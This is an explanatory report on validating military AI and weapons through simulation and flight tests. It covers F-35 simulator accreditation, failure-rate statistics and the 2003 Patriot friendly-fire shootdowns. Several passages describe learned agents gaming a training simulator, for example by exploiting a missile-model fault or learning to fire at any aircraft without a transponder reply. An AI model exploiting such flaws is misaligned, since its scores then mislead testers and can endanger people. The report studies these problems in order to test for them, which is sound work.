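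The 65 deficiencies do not necessarily invalidate the trials. Each is a failure to meet the simulator's requirements, and a deficiency affecting a weapon nobody used, for example, would not change the result. DOT&E's approval also carries some weight because it is independent of the programme office and had criticised the JSE for years. But the public reports do not list the deficiencies or the limitations, and DOT&E classified its final report of February 2024. Outsiders can therefore see that the Pentagon went through the procedure, but they cannot tell how closely the simulator matched the aircraft.

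The accreditation also covered only one version of the F-35's software. Engineers began fitting a model of a newer version into the JSE in August 2024. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, they planned to finish validating it in time for accreditation at Patuxent River in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. New checks are sensible because testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the new software in fiscal 2025, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for so few later updates of the model.

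At that pace, revalidation takes more than two years for a single software version. ACE's developers retrained agents daily, so a programme that wanted simulated trials of such agents to count could not repeat the whole process after each retraining. It could keep the validated models of the aircraft, sensors and weapons, provided they had not changed, and rerun the trials with the new agent. It would still have to check whether the new agent flew in ways the original validation had covered.

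### The least data where it matters most

The Pentagon built the JSE because its ranges lacked the latest enemy systems in realistic numbers. The same shortage makes the simulator hard to validate, because testers cannot compare simulated runs with matching live flights against a radar they do not have. Open-air flights can supply good data on the F-35's own behaviour but much less on how enemy systems behave. DOT&E warned that without open-air data the JSE might misrepresent the F-35 and give "misleading results" to the people who relied on it.

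The emulators help, but they are also a kind of simulation. If an emulator and the JSE's model of the same radar come from the same intelligence estimate, they will agree even when the estimate is wrong. A matched run would show that the F-35's sensors respond correctly to the expected signal, but not that the real radar sends that signal.

Another problem is that testers might have live data on an aircraft facing four radar emulators but need to predict what happens against forty. If the simulator correctly predicts how the results change from one emulator to four, that is some evidence that its method works. However, forty radars might share information or overload the aircraft's computers in ways that four would not.

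Analysts can handle poor data by varying the doubtful figure and checking whether the conclusion changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pilots complete 90 per cent of their simulated missions if an enemy missile has a range of 60 miles, 85 per cent if the range is 80, and 40 per cent if it is 100. If intelligence officers are confident that the range is below 80 miles, the aircraft's good result is fairly secure. If they think 100 is possible, better intelligence might show whether the result holds, but more simulated missions will not.

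The JSE was still a reasonable choice. The practical alternatives were to leave dense defences out of the test or to extrapolate from smaller flights, and extrapolation needs many of the same assumptions but doesn't force testers to state them as precisely. The simulated missions are stronger evidence about how the F-35 and its pilots handle a complicated battle than about how well a particular enemy missile performs.

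### Training in a simulator and judging in one

A simulator can be good enough for training before it is good enough for a test. The Navy says pilots can fly more sorties in the JSE in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. This practice is useful even if a simulated missile flies slightly too far, since a pilot can learn the correct range from a briefing. In a scored trial, the same error could turn a loss into a win. DOT&E therefore objected in 2020 when the programme office moved management of the JSE into its training-systems branch. The programme later planned to have the newer F-35 model ready for training before it was accredited for testing.

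The requirements for training and testing simulators differ even more when agents are learned. Training requires fast, varied episodes, and domain randomisation deliberately makes most of them inaccurate. Testers want the most accurate simulation of the real aircraft available, even if each run takes as long as a real fight.

An agent may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as Javorsek noticed early in ACE. Suppose a programming fault makes a simulated missile lose track of any aircraft that reverses its turn at a certain distance. Human pilots do this in one engagement in a hundred, so the fault raises their survival rate by at most one percentage point, and testers could reasonably accept the simulator. An agent practising in it would survive more often when it made that turn by chance, and after millions of episodes it might make the turn every time. It might then survive 95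 per cent of simulated engagements but only half of real ones.

Ten thousand more trials in the same simulator would give 95 per cent again, with a very small margin of error. An agent may spend most of its time in conditions that human pilots rarely enter, so accreditation based on how humans fly does not automatically extend to it. Engineers can record the manoeuvres the agent relies on most, fly them in a real aircraft and compare the measurements with the simulator's results. This is a far better use of scarce flying hours than repeating typical manoeuvres, but it cannot check the model of a missile that the testers do not have.

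### How separate the two simulators need to be

Testing the agent in a second simulator can expose the fault if the second simulator doesn't share it. Simulators from different companies might still use the same flight model or the same file of intelligence estimates, and would then share any errors in it. A second copy of the same simulator would expose even fewer faults. The Air Force planned to open a JSE site at Nellis Air Force Base with the same F-35 configuration that pilots flew in the 2023 trials. Testing an agent at both sites could reveal a faulty installation, but not a missile model that was wrong at both.

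Developers have good reason to want the training simulator to resemble the one used for judging, because an agent may otherwise fail when the judges' missile model is wrong and the one it trained with was right. Testers should investigate any large difference between an agent's scores in the two simulators, and a live measurement may be the only way to tell which simulator is wrong.

Separation can also weaken if developers repeatedly submit new versions of an agent to the judges' simulator and choose among them by score. Testers can limit this by restricting the number of attempts, withholding detailed results and saving some scenarios for the final trial.

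The JSE would probably be too slow for an agent's main training, because it runs real aircraft software and works with human pilots in real time. This makes it a natural candidate for judging agents instead, as long as developers do not train them against copies of its threat models.

### Uncrewed aircraft in the JSE

In January 2026 the Navy announced a demonstration in which F-35 pilots in the JSE fought complex threats while using touch-screen tablets to control several simulated Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The aim was to develop tactics, according to the announcement, which Southern Maryland News Net published as *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*. The announcement does not identify the software that flew the drones, or state whether that software was learned or whether anyone scored its decisions.

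The demonstration was a cheap way to find out how many drones a busy pilot can direct and which orders the tablet should offer. It did not test an autonomous agent the way the 64 missions tested the F-35. FlightGlobal thought the Navy was several years from fielding such an aircraft, so the Navy could have had little or no flight data with which to validate the simulated drones. It could already validate the F-35's side of the exercise, but would have to validate the simulated drone's airframe, sensors and data link as real drones began to fly.

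## How much confidence a number of trials can give

F-35 pilots flew 64 scored missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, and each of Have Remy's agents may have had about 20 test points in the air. Even if every trial had succeeded, the results would have ruled out only fairly high failure rates.

### A run of trials without a failure

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails one time in ten still has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five trials, so five successes are weak evidence against that failure rate. Testers commonly rule out a rate only if it would have given the agent less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. The borderline rate solves

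(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 20 trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 27 | 10.5 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means an agent with a failure rate above the claimed limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the agent that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

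At Have Remy's pace of about 17 test points a flight, 2,995 trials would take about 176 flights, and 29,956 would take more than 1,700. For comparison, ACE flew the X-62A 21 times in ten months. Even an agent that fails on average only once in 10,000 trials has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 2,995. After one failure, the testers would need about 4,740 trials in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

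The 10.5 per cent row applies to HAVE HEAT's 27 intercepts only if the agent made exactly 27 attempts, and nobody has published the number of attempts. The limit would be about 16 per cent with one failure in 28 attempts, and about 47 per cent with 13 failures in 40.

### Why flight tests are not a random sample

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that each condition occurs as often in the trials as it will in service, and that the software stays the same. Flight testing breaks all of these assumptions to some extent.

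Trials on one flight share the weather, the aircraft and often the opponent. HAVE HEAT spread its intercepts over eight flights. If the conditions on each flight completely decided whether its intercepts succeeded, there were only eight independent trials, and the limit would be 31 per cent even with no failures. The right figure is probably between 10.5 and 31 per cent, but calculating it would require each flight's results.

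Engineers choose test conditions deliberately rather than at random. They pick conditions that answer a question about the aircraft, start with easy ones and leave out those they consider too dangerous. This is sensible, but the resulting success rate may be much higher or lower than the rate in service. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

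An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the agent fails. Suppose that one turn always defeats the agent, and that test pilots fly it in one fight in 1,000. A hundred trials would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If an enemy discovered the turn and used it in every fight, the same agent's failure rate would rise from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent.

A software repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long failure-free run after the repair can rule this out, so a strict tester restarts the count of trials after each change. With retraining as frequent as ACE's, a version might fly only five engagements, too few on their own to rule out a failure rate of 40 per cent.

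### Why more simulation does not remove the limit

Simulators can supply millions of trials of one unchanged agent in randomly drawn conditions, which meets all three assumptions. But the result applies to the simulated world. Let Δ be the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any event. Failure is one such event, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + Δ.

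After a million flawless episodes, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the simulated failure rate is below 3 in a million. But if Δ, the gap between the real and simulated failure rates, may be as large as 1 percentage point, the upper limit on the real rate is 1.0003 per cent, and a billion more flawless episodes would lower it by less than 0.0003 percentage points. The real rate could be far lower, because the simulator's errors may not affect this agent, but simulation alone cannot show this.

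One example is the false targets that misled the Dutch interceptor drone but never appeared in its simulator. If they appeared in 1 per cent of real engagements and the drone always chased them, it would miss at least 1 per cent of its real targets, however well it did in simulation.

Reducing Δ takes live trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an event missing from the simulator happens less than 1 per cent of the time in reality, testers need 299 live trials in which it doesn't occur. Δ covers every event, including those that nobody thought to look for, so validation that compares a few chosen quantities, like the F-35 simulator's, can show that Δ is large but can hardly show that it is small.

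### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers debated this question for ordinary software long before agents were trained to fly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that failure rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one. They saw little hope of speeding up the tests, because flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, usually uses its computer's full capacity, and needs someone to check its answers.

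Cheap computing has weakened that part of their argument. At the speed Sun and Tan measured, 104 times real time, 10,000 copies of a simulator would simulate 1.14 million years of flying in about 13 months. However, the result would still be subject to Δ, which would also have to be below one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. Suppose a tester has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

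t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 100 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 10 hours without one is 91 per cent. The chance falls to 50 per cent for another 100 hours and 9 per cent for another 1,000. Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. In one command and control system, total running time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

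In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Measuring that death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

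These arguments apply only to some requirements. About 100 flights can show whether a drone wins nine fights in ten against a given opponent, but showing that it would fire at an airliner less than once in 100,000 encounters takes nearly 300,000 trials without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because a complex system that is more likely to fail may also give better protection from the enemy. They also cite British nuclear guidance that designers should never assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, which is about the lowest rate that 30,000 trials without a failure could demonstrate.

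Civil aviation dealt with the problem by asking for good development practice instead of a measured failure rate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, objects that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

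### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random trials test situations the agent handles easily. In a method called falsification, another program varies the starting positions, the weather or the opponent's moves to try to make the agent fail. That program may learn by trial and error, with a reward for every crash it causes. Engineers can fix a fault found this way without knowing how often it would have occurred.

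Falsification does not produce a failure rate, because the search concentrates on bad conditions and ignores how common they are. It also tends to find only some of the ways an agent can fail, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). So if a search finds no failures, the agent may be good or the search may have been poor.

Importance sampling does give a rate. Engineers make a dangerous condition more common in simulation, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

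estimated failure rate = average of [ 1 if the agent fails, otherwise 0 ] × (real frequency of the condition / simulated frequency).

Suppose missile warnings arrive late in one engagement in 10,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 engagements with late warnings in half of them, which is 5,000 times as often as in reality. If the missile hits the aircraft in 250 of the 500 late cases, each hit counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimated rate of failure from late warnings is 1 in 20,000. Ordinary simulation would need five million engagements to produce 250 such hits.

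This method works only if the frequency of one in 10,000 is right, which takes real data, and if engineers choose the right danger. In the example, the other 500 engagements had normal warnings. Even if the agent survived them all, they only show that its failure rate with a normal warning is below 0.6 per cent. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) makes the same point about programs that learn which conditions to sample, whose estimates are only as good as their coverage of the rare failures.

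Methods for estimating the probability of rare failures have improved quickly. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, though for numerical examples rather than learned agents. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, found that common versions of cross-entropy-based importance sampling become slow and unstable when failures are very rare, and proposed a sampling method that explores extreme cases better.

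In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in learned agents by altering the agent instead of its environment. They adjust a copy of the agent's neural network until the behaviour becomes common, then correct the estimate for this change. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and on more than 300 kinds of rare event, the rarest with a probability of one in a billion. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 billion runs to estimate that probability to within roughly 10 per cent.

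The range is impressive, but the method measures only the risk from randomness in the agent's own choices. A policy that always gives the same command for the same observation has no such randomness, so its rare failures would have to come from the weather, the sensors or the opponent.

### Combining simulated and live trials

Testers can also use a few live trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each real trial in the simulator under the same conditions and calculate

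estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the matched trials.

Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated fights. In 60 matched pairs of simulated and live fights, it wins 54 in the simulator and 48 in the air, so its live win rate is ten percentage points lower. Subtracting that difference from 90 per cent gives an estimated real win rate of 80 per cent. If the same conditions are difficult in both settings, the differences within pairs vary less than the live results do, and testers get a more precise estimate from the same number of flights.

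The researchers tested this method on a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 matched trials. The benefit depended on the correlation between real and simulated scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that simulated scores don't help predict real ones. With a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent. For a different policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20 per cent. When that same policy started only from its easier positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the method gave no reduction. The team ran up to 50,000 simulated trials, but the benefit had levelled off by 5,000.

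Saving a quarter of the trials is useful when each one is a flight, but that figure applies to average performance, and the method helps much less with rare failures. If 60 matched pairs all ended the same way in simulation and in live trials, the simulator could still be wrong about up to 4.9 per cent of outcomes under the zero-failure formula.

A bad simulator can also make testers overconfident. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) removes this risk with a method that places bets against each possible success rate, using the results of live trials, and discards the rate if the bets win enough. The simulator's results are used only to set the size of the bets. A better simulator lets testers discard wrong rates after fewer live trials, but the stated confidence holds even if the simulator is bad. It also holds whenever testers choose to stop, whereas with ordinary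 methods, stopping as soon as the results look good makes the agent seem better than it is.

Both methods can correct for a poor simulator but not for a poor choice of test points, because they assume that the real trials are independent and come from the conditions the agent will meet in service.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Testers rarely know nothing about an agent before it flies. Zhao and colleagues combine what they already believe with the trial results, using a cautious form of Bayesian statistics. An assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. The method then assumes the worst that fits this statement. If the agent meets the target, it only just does so, and if it doesn't, its failure rate is only just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. After n trials without a failure,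 the probability that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ].

Suppose the assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the agent fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000. This takes 1,731 trials, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary formula. An assessor who starts out only 50 per cent confident needs 3,270. That is more than the ordinary formula requires, partly because the 95 per cent here is the probability that the agent itself is good enough, which is a stronger claim than the ordinary formula supports.

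The saving depends on whether the assessor has earned the 80 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, a person with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Three good agents out of three would justify 80 per cent confidence, but only if someone had shown that each met the target of 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 trials per agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing some of the confidence from simulation and from checks of the simpler safety systems around the agent. They also extend the method to retrained software, but the assessor then has to state how the new failure rate relates to the old one.

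Even a cautious assessment can be wrong if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record each error but not its type, such as whether a car's safety monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to allow for the missing detail. A drone's log would likewise need to distinguish between labelling an airliner as hostile and missing an enemy aircraft.

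### Proving some of the parts

A proof can cover every case, including those too rare to test. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues wrote that, despite intense research, nobody could yet prove the design of a self-driving car's learned software correct. Proving something about a simple monitor that can override the agent, such as Guardrails on the X-62A, is more practical. If the monitor provably keeps the aircraft above its minimum altitude whenever its sensors and flight model are right, the trials only have to measure how often the sensors or the model are wrong.

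Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a description of the system, such as Guardrails' windless model, not to the system itself. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) tries to close this gap by calculating a limit on how far a simulator's predictions can be from the real motion, and the probability that the limit holds. A proof that allows for any error within the limit would then apply to the real aircraft with that probability. A tighter limit needs denser samples of the aircraft's possible states, and the number of samples grows quickly. Taking ten values for each of six quantities, such as height and speed, requires a million samples.

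Multiplying the failure rates of an agent and its monitor gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. If they were independent and each failed once in 1,000 trials, both would fail together once in a million, and testers could support this with about 3,000 trials of each instead of three million of the pair. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program each processed a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An agent and its monitor may share a navigation unit, so a single fault could cause both to fail. If such faults caused one in ten of the agent's failures, the two would fail together at least once in 10,000 trials, 100 times the rate calculated by multiplication.

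## Faults that testing missed: Patriot missiles and later autonomous systems

In March 2003, a single fault caused two checks to fail at once, and a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet over Kuwait, killing its crew of two. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, had been in service since 1984 and had been through years of tests and one earlier war. Official inquiries and Army researchers have since explained much of what went wrong, so the two losses can be compared with what the tests had covered.

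Engineers wrote the rules Patriot's computer used to label whatever the radar detected, rather than training the system by trial and error.

### How Patriot chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers oversee the fighting. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies each object the radar is following, called a track, by how it flies and whether it answers an identification signal. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

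*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, considers automatic firing reasonable for Safeguard because people would accept a very high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where a track is much more likely to be harmless, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

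### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards its base. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

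The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The board found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and that a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

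Identification friend or foe (IFF) should still have saved the Tornado. A ground unit sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 signals but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's transponder had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

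The missing reply counted against the Tornado twice. The computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew then checked the computer's label by signalling the same dead transponder. The board listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but they made no difference if the power failure stopped the transponder from replying in any mode.

Headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace and could have provided a separate check. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with better information, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

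The board says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The longer figure may run from the symbol's first appearance and the shorter one from a later step, though neither document explains what it measured. The difference matters because the board believed that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. The Army, however, had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

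US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and blamed the transponder for the misidentification, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but counted those rules among the causes.

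### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar on 2 April caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

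Central Command gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. The reports reinforced one another, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary did not explain how so many people could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

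Interference between radars might explain it. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. If two radars of the same type are tracking the same aircraft, one may time an echo of the other's pulse instead of its own and calculate the wrong distance. This creates a ghost target. Suppose the timing between the two radars' pulses drifts by 10 microseconds every second. The ghost then appears to move at

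(300,000,000 × 0.00001) / 2 = 1,500 metres per second,

which is a missile's speed, even if the real aircraft is flying at 250. As his title admits, Postol was guessing. If he was right, placing more batteries close together would produce more false missiles, and could also make several crews see them at once. Two batteries that agree would then be much weaker evidence than two independent observers.

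### What testing had found before the war

| Condition in Iraq | Evidence from before the war |
|---|---|
| The computer labels an aircraft as a missile | Tests and exercises had shown this repeatedly |
| An aircraft does not answer the identification signal | Exercises had shown that Mode 4 performed badly; the Tornado's unannounced power failure apparently came to light only in the inquiry |
| About 60 batteries operate in one war | No public account describes a test on this scale |
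| Friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one | Tests included friendly aircraft, presumably in far smaller numbers |
| The crew has to notice that the computer is wrong | Developers assumed that crews could do this, and nobody tested it |

The most serious fault, the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft, was long-standing. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot crews in tests with real aircraft would have shot down friendly planes if their missiles had been real. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" (killing one's own side) in the early 1990s. The military later confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002.

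Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully fix the misclassification and that the warnings were never included in crew training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found the same neglect of IFF. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Requiring realistic tests would not have prevented these failures, because testing had already revealed both faults.

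Testing provided much less information about the scale of the war. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries and its allies 22, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, or one for every 4,000-plus friendly flights. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for these conditions.

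Patriot shot down two of those 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. By the zero-failure formula, testers would need about 61,000 flights without a shootdown to show that the true rate was lower. At the wartime rate, a test that sent 50 friendly aircraft past a battery would have about one chance in 400 of producing a shootdown. Yet the two shootdowns were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US batteries, because there were so few real missiles to fire at. Earlier exercises had exposed the fault with far fewer flights, probably because they put aircraft in positions where a battery was likely to misjudge them, and most wartime sorties avoided those positions.

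The Arms Control Association describes four trials in 2002 of the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3. Of the seven interceptors that crews meant to fire, two destroyed their targets, one hit its target without destroying it, one missed and three did not launch. Even seven hits would have shown only that the missile could reach its target, not whether the target was an enemy.

Testing that question at battalion level requires hardware-in-the-loop rigs that can feed the batteries realistic numbers of tracks, including friendly aircraft, and crews who behave as they would in war. Hawley writes that testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires. When crews did badly, officials usually called it an isolated training problem to fix later, and most of those problems stayed unfixed.

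### After the war

The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tested the new version in 2006. It also tried a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, meant to give the people who decide on a launch more complete information than two soldiers in a van could have. During the test, Hawley's team again saw lost tracks, broken network links and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The crews had not reached the planned standard beforehand, so it was hard to tell how much the new software and centre had helped. The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems.

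A later change addressed the problem that the officer at headquarters had run into. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. This is clearer than putting launchers on standby because getting ready and agreeing to fire are separate actions. However, it takes time that crews may not have when many missiles attack. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

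### What applies to learned agents

The British board could identify a specific list of criteria and recommend a shorter one. A neural network has no such list, so to correct a similar fault, engineers would have to retrain it and recheck everything else it does. Rule-based software is easier to correct in this respect, yet Patriot's faults persisted for a decade.

Like Patriot, a trained agent could fire on friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed. Suppose most training episodes contain incoming missiles, few contain friendly aircraft, and every friendly aircraft has a working transponder. The agent would score well by firing at anything that sends no transponder signal. Adding broken transponders to the simulator would teach it to be more careful, but only if the designers thought to include them and the reward for sparing a friendly aircraft outweighed the penalty for the occasional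 missile that got through.

The Patriot's problem with human supervision also applies to later autonomous systems. The Army expected Patriot operators to catch the computer's mistakes, but trained them to trust it and gave them little information it did not already have. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Where a pilot decides whether to fire on an agent's cue, as on the Gripen E, testers could add a few false targets to a trial without warning the pilot and count how many the pilot fires at.

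Test results may not carry over between users of similar technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis air-defence system and finds that organisations can use the same tools very differently. An agent that is safe when used by experienced test pilots might be less safe when used by a tired crew after a few weeks' training.

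### Newer systems, thinner records

Few later failures can be traced to testing in this way. There appears to be no published inquiry like the British one into the problems in the US Navy's drone-boat tests of 2025, or into the misses of AI-guided strike drones in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026. Makers' claims and anonymous reports do not establish whether testers had missed a fault, found it or never looked for it. To establish that, investigators would need to know the number of attempts, the conditions and the software version.

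### Combat as the final test

Armed forces sometimes treat combat as the last tier of testing, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. In the war, about 60 Patriot batteries operated under the same crowded sky, which had not happened in any known exercise. Commanders changed how they used the launchers within days of losing the Tornado, although years of warnings from exercises had achieved little. An enemy who jams radio links or changes tactics every week can also reveal weaknesses that a test team would not think to look for.

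But changing a fielded weapon in days is risky, because the new version goes into combat with even less testing than the old one had. The standby procedure, introduced after the Tornado's loss, helped to cause the second shootdown. A short rehearsal with the batteries in automatic mode might have shown that an order to get ready had become an order to fire.

Combat also tests a system only against what the enemy happens to do. Iraq's aircraft stayed on the ground throughout the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so it provided no evidence of how well Patriot would tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones in a contested sky. The 1991 war had misled the Army. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army took this as a success, came to rely on the automatic mode, and reduced its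 crews' training and experience.

The records are often poor as well. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 had happened. Records are even harder to get from weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. Suppose an army launches 100 attack drones and receives video of 40 hits and 20 misses, but loses contact with the other 40. The hit rate among recorded attacks is 67 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Jamming is a likely reason for losing contact, so the missing records would probably come from the hardest attacks, which engineers most need to study.

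Armies and manufacturers can also choose what to publish. A team from the American television station CBS-11 spent time with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait and reported that its batteries had seen hundreds of false missile tracks, which the Army's widely published account of Patriot's performance did not mention. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to The Washington Post, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* notes that a separate British inquiry into friendly fire on a Royal Marines landing craft finished in December 2003, but the public did not see the report until February 2006. Developers inside the military may learn sooner, but outsiders cannot check what they have learned.

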